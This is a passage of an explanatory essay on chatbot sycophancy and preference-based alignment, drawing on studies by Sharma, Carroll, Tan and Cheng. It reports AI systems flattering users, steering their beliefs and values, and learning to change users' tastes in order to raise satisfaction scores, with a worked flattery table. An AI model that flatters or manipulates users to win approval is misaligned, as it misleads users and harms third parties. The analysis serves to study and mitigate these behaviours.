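The experiment shows that a good average can hide harm to vulnerable users. It doesn't show how common such users are, because the researchers designed them to be gullible and to reward harmful answers. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations before training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

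In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. In 1.5 million ordinary conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred less than once per thousand conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

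These ratings can't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. The researchers therefore also took a reward model that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and tested it on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers barely changed the share of harmful answers. The broader standard seems to have removed most of the preference for harmful answers, but it didn't create a preference against them.

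### When today's answers change tomorrow's choices

So far the user's taste has stayed the same, but a system's answers may change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. It is then unclear whether the system should satisfy his old preference or his new one.

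The same problem can arise with flattery. Suppose a user values a candid answer at 1 and a flattering one at −1. After one flattering answer, the user gets used to it and values flattery at 2 and candour at 0. Over ten questions, the total value depends on which taste the system counts:

| Taste used to judge the answers | Always candid | Always flattering |
|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at each moment | 10 | 17 |
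| The user's taste at the start | 10 | −10 |
| The user's taste at the end | 10 | 20 |

A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will annoy the user once to get nine pleased reactions. Flattery scores even better when judged by the user's final taste. Judging by their original taste avoids this problem here, but a system that does so will keep flattering a user who starts out fond of flattery, even if they would otherwise have outgrown it.

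Serving someone's original taste can also make them miserable. In another example from the paper, Derek wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that acts on this wish persuades him to become a poet and keeps him at it.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose which preferences count, and each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, so the system can do nothing if those versions disagree enough.

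The algorithms in the earlier cases treat a user's taste as fixed or as changing independently of what they show, so they aren't choosing answers in order to change it, but they could still change it by accident. A system that shows more flattery after a user picks it a few times may get the user used to it, and the user's later picks will then seem to confirm the original estimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a high rate of satisfied preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want.

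### Should a system give people what they choose?

One view is that people's choices should be respected and that overriding them is paternalistic. Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may know they were partly at fault, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can't judge each case better than the user can. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees argued in 2020 that adults should be free to use an app that let them create chatbot friends. When the company released a less flattering model in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Sharma and colleagues, who worry about the effects of agreeable chatbots, also warn that an AI can disempower users by replacing their value judgments with its own, even with good intentions.

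This argument is strongest when people know what they are choosing. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who picks an answer because it seems impartial hasn't chosen flattery, so giving them more of it doesn't respect their choice. This objection doesn't apply to a user who knowingly asks for comfort, but the chatbot's answer also affects the friend on the other side of the quarrel, who didn't choose it.

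Another view is that a system should serve what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. The system still follows the user's own values and corrects only for mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages written by Claude and later regretted it, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". A system that followed their considered preference would have helped them find their own words.

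But nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so the system has to predict it, and a designer who trusts the prediction can use it to override almost any choice a person actually makes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that people's values also change through drift or by taking up a new way of life. The later values aren't necessarily better informed than the earlier ones, so more information doesn't tell a designer which to serve. Asking people afterwards may not help either, because flattery made participants surer that they were right, and they might still approve of it on reflection.

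Tan and colleagues reject preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. In their view, an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role. A general chatbot should act as a good assistant, which means respecting the user's values even when these conflict with an immediate request, helping with hard choices without claiming to know the best option, and not manipulating the user. They note that much of today's training already works this way, because annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but it uses them to work out how to help.

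But somebody has to define a good assistant. Tan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standard, and they leave most of its content open. Until that negotiation happens, companies set the standard themselves. A written standard also does little if other measures determine what gets released. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company released the update because users liked it.

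The three views rarely conflict over small matters. Tan and colleagues accept a single learned score for tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people readily trade one quality against another. UserAlign's dinner suggestions are similar. But in the experiments, people rated flattering advice about a quarrel more highly partly because they mistook it for something else, which is a good reason not to treat a user's choice of such advice as decisive.

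### Asking for feedback later

A system could wait before it asks whether an answer helped. After the incident, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not report a test of this in either of its accounts. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed give some indirect evidence. Ratings were well below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values, often with regret, but above average for those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Later feedback can therefore reveal harm that people notice, but not a false belief they still hold.

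Delayed measures can also favour flattery, as return visits did in OpenAI's test. Carroll and colleagues show that looking further ahead can help or harm. It lets a system take into account the trust that clickbait loses over time, but it also gives the system time to benefit from changing the user. In the example of the user who gets used to flattery, a system that looks no more than two questions ahead stays candid, while one that looks four or more ahead starts to flatter.

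Delay also slows learning. A user who gives one rating a month would need ten months to give as many judgments as UserAlign's participants did in one short session. A single rating may also cover dozens of answers without showing which ones helped.

### Personalising only the style

A designer could let users' choices affect tone, length and format, but not whether the system agrees with them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content, making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, whereas approval had a large effect. This suggests that a chatbot can be friendly without distorting people's judgment, as long as it doesn't also take their side, and that a colder tone wouldn't make flattery safe.

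Removing agreement from the list of features doesn't stop the system from rewarding it. If warm answers also tend to agree with the user, the system will count picks for agreement as picks for warmth, just as AMPLe would misread a quality missing from its list. A safer method is to settle the content first and then write it in two styles. Both answers might tell the user that they owe their friend an apology, one gently and the other bluntly. The user's pick then can't reward agreement. T-POP in its present form couldn't guarantee that the content stays the same, because its reward influences every word.

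Style and content are also hard to separate completely. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who prefers short answers could lose the same information if the system cuts it to save space.

### Letting users see and edit the profile

A system could also show users what it has inferred from their quick reactions, in a line such as "prefers answers that take your side". Users could then consider the inference and reject it. This partly answers the objection about paternalism, because the user makes the correction. It would also help people who had mistaken flattery for impartial advice.

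OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. By late 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". But choosing a setting is different from correcting a learned profile. Neither OpenAI's accounts nor the experiments on flattery test whether such corrections leave people better off.

The results will probably be modest. People's stated priorities often do little to predict which answers they reward, so a user may delete the line about taking their side but keep picking answers that side with them. Unless the system gives the edit priority over later picks, it will soon relearn the preference. A wrong profile could also change the preferences of the user who reads it, as the swapped photographs did in the choice-blindness experiments. To reduce this risk, the system could show two opposite descriptions and ask which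 fits, without revealing which it had inferred.
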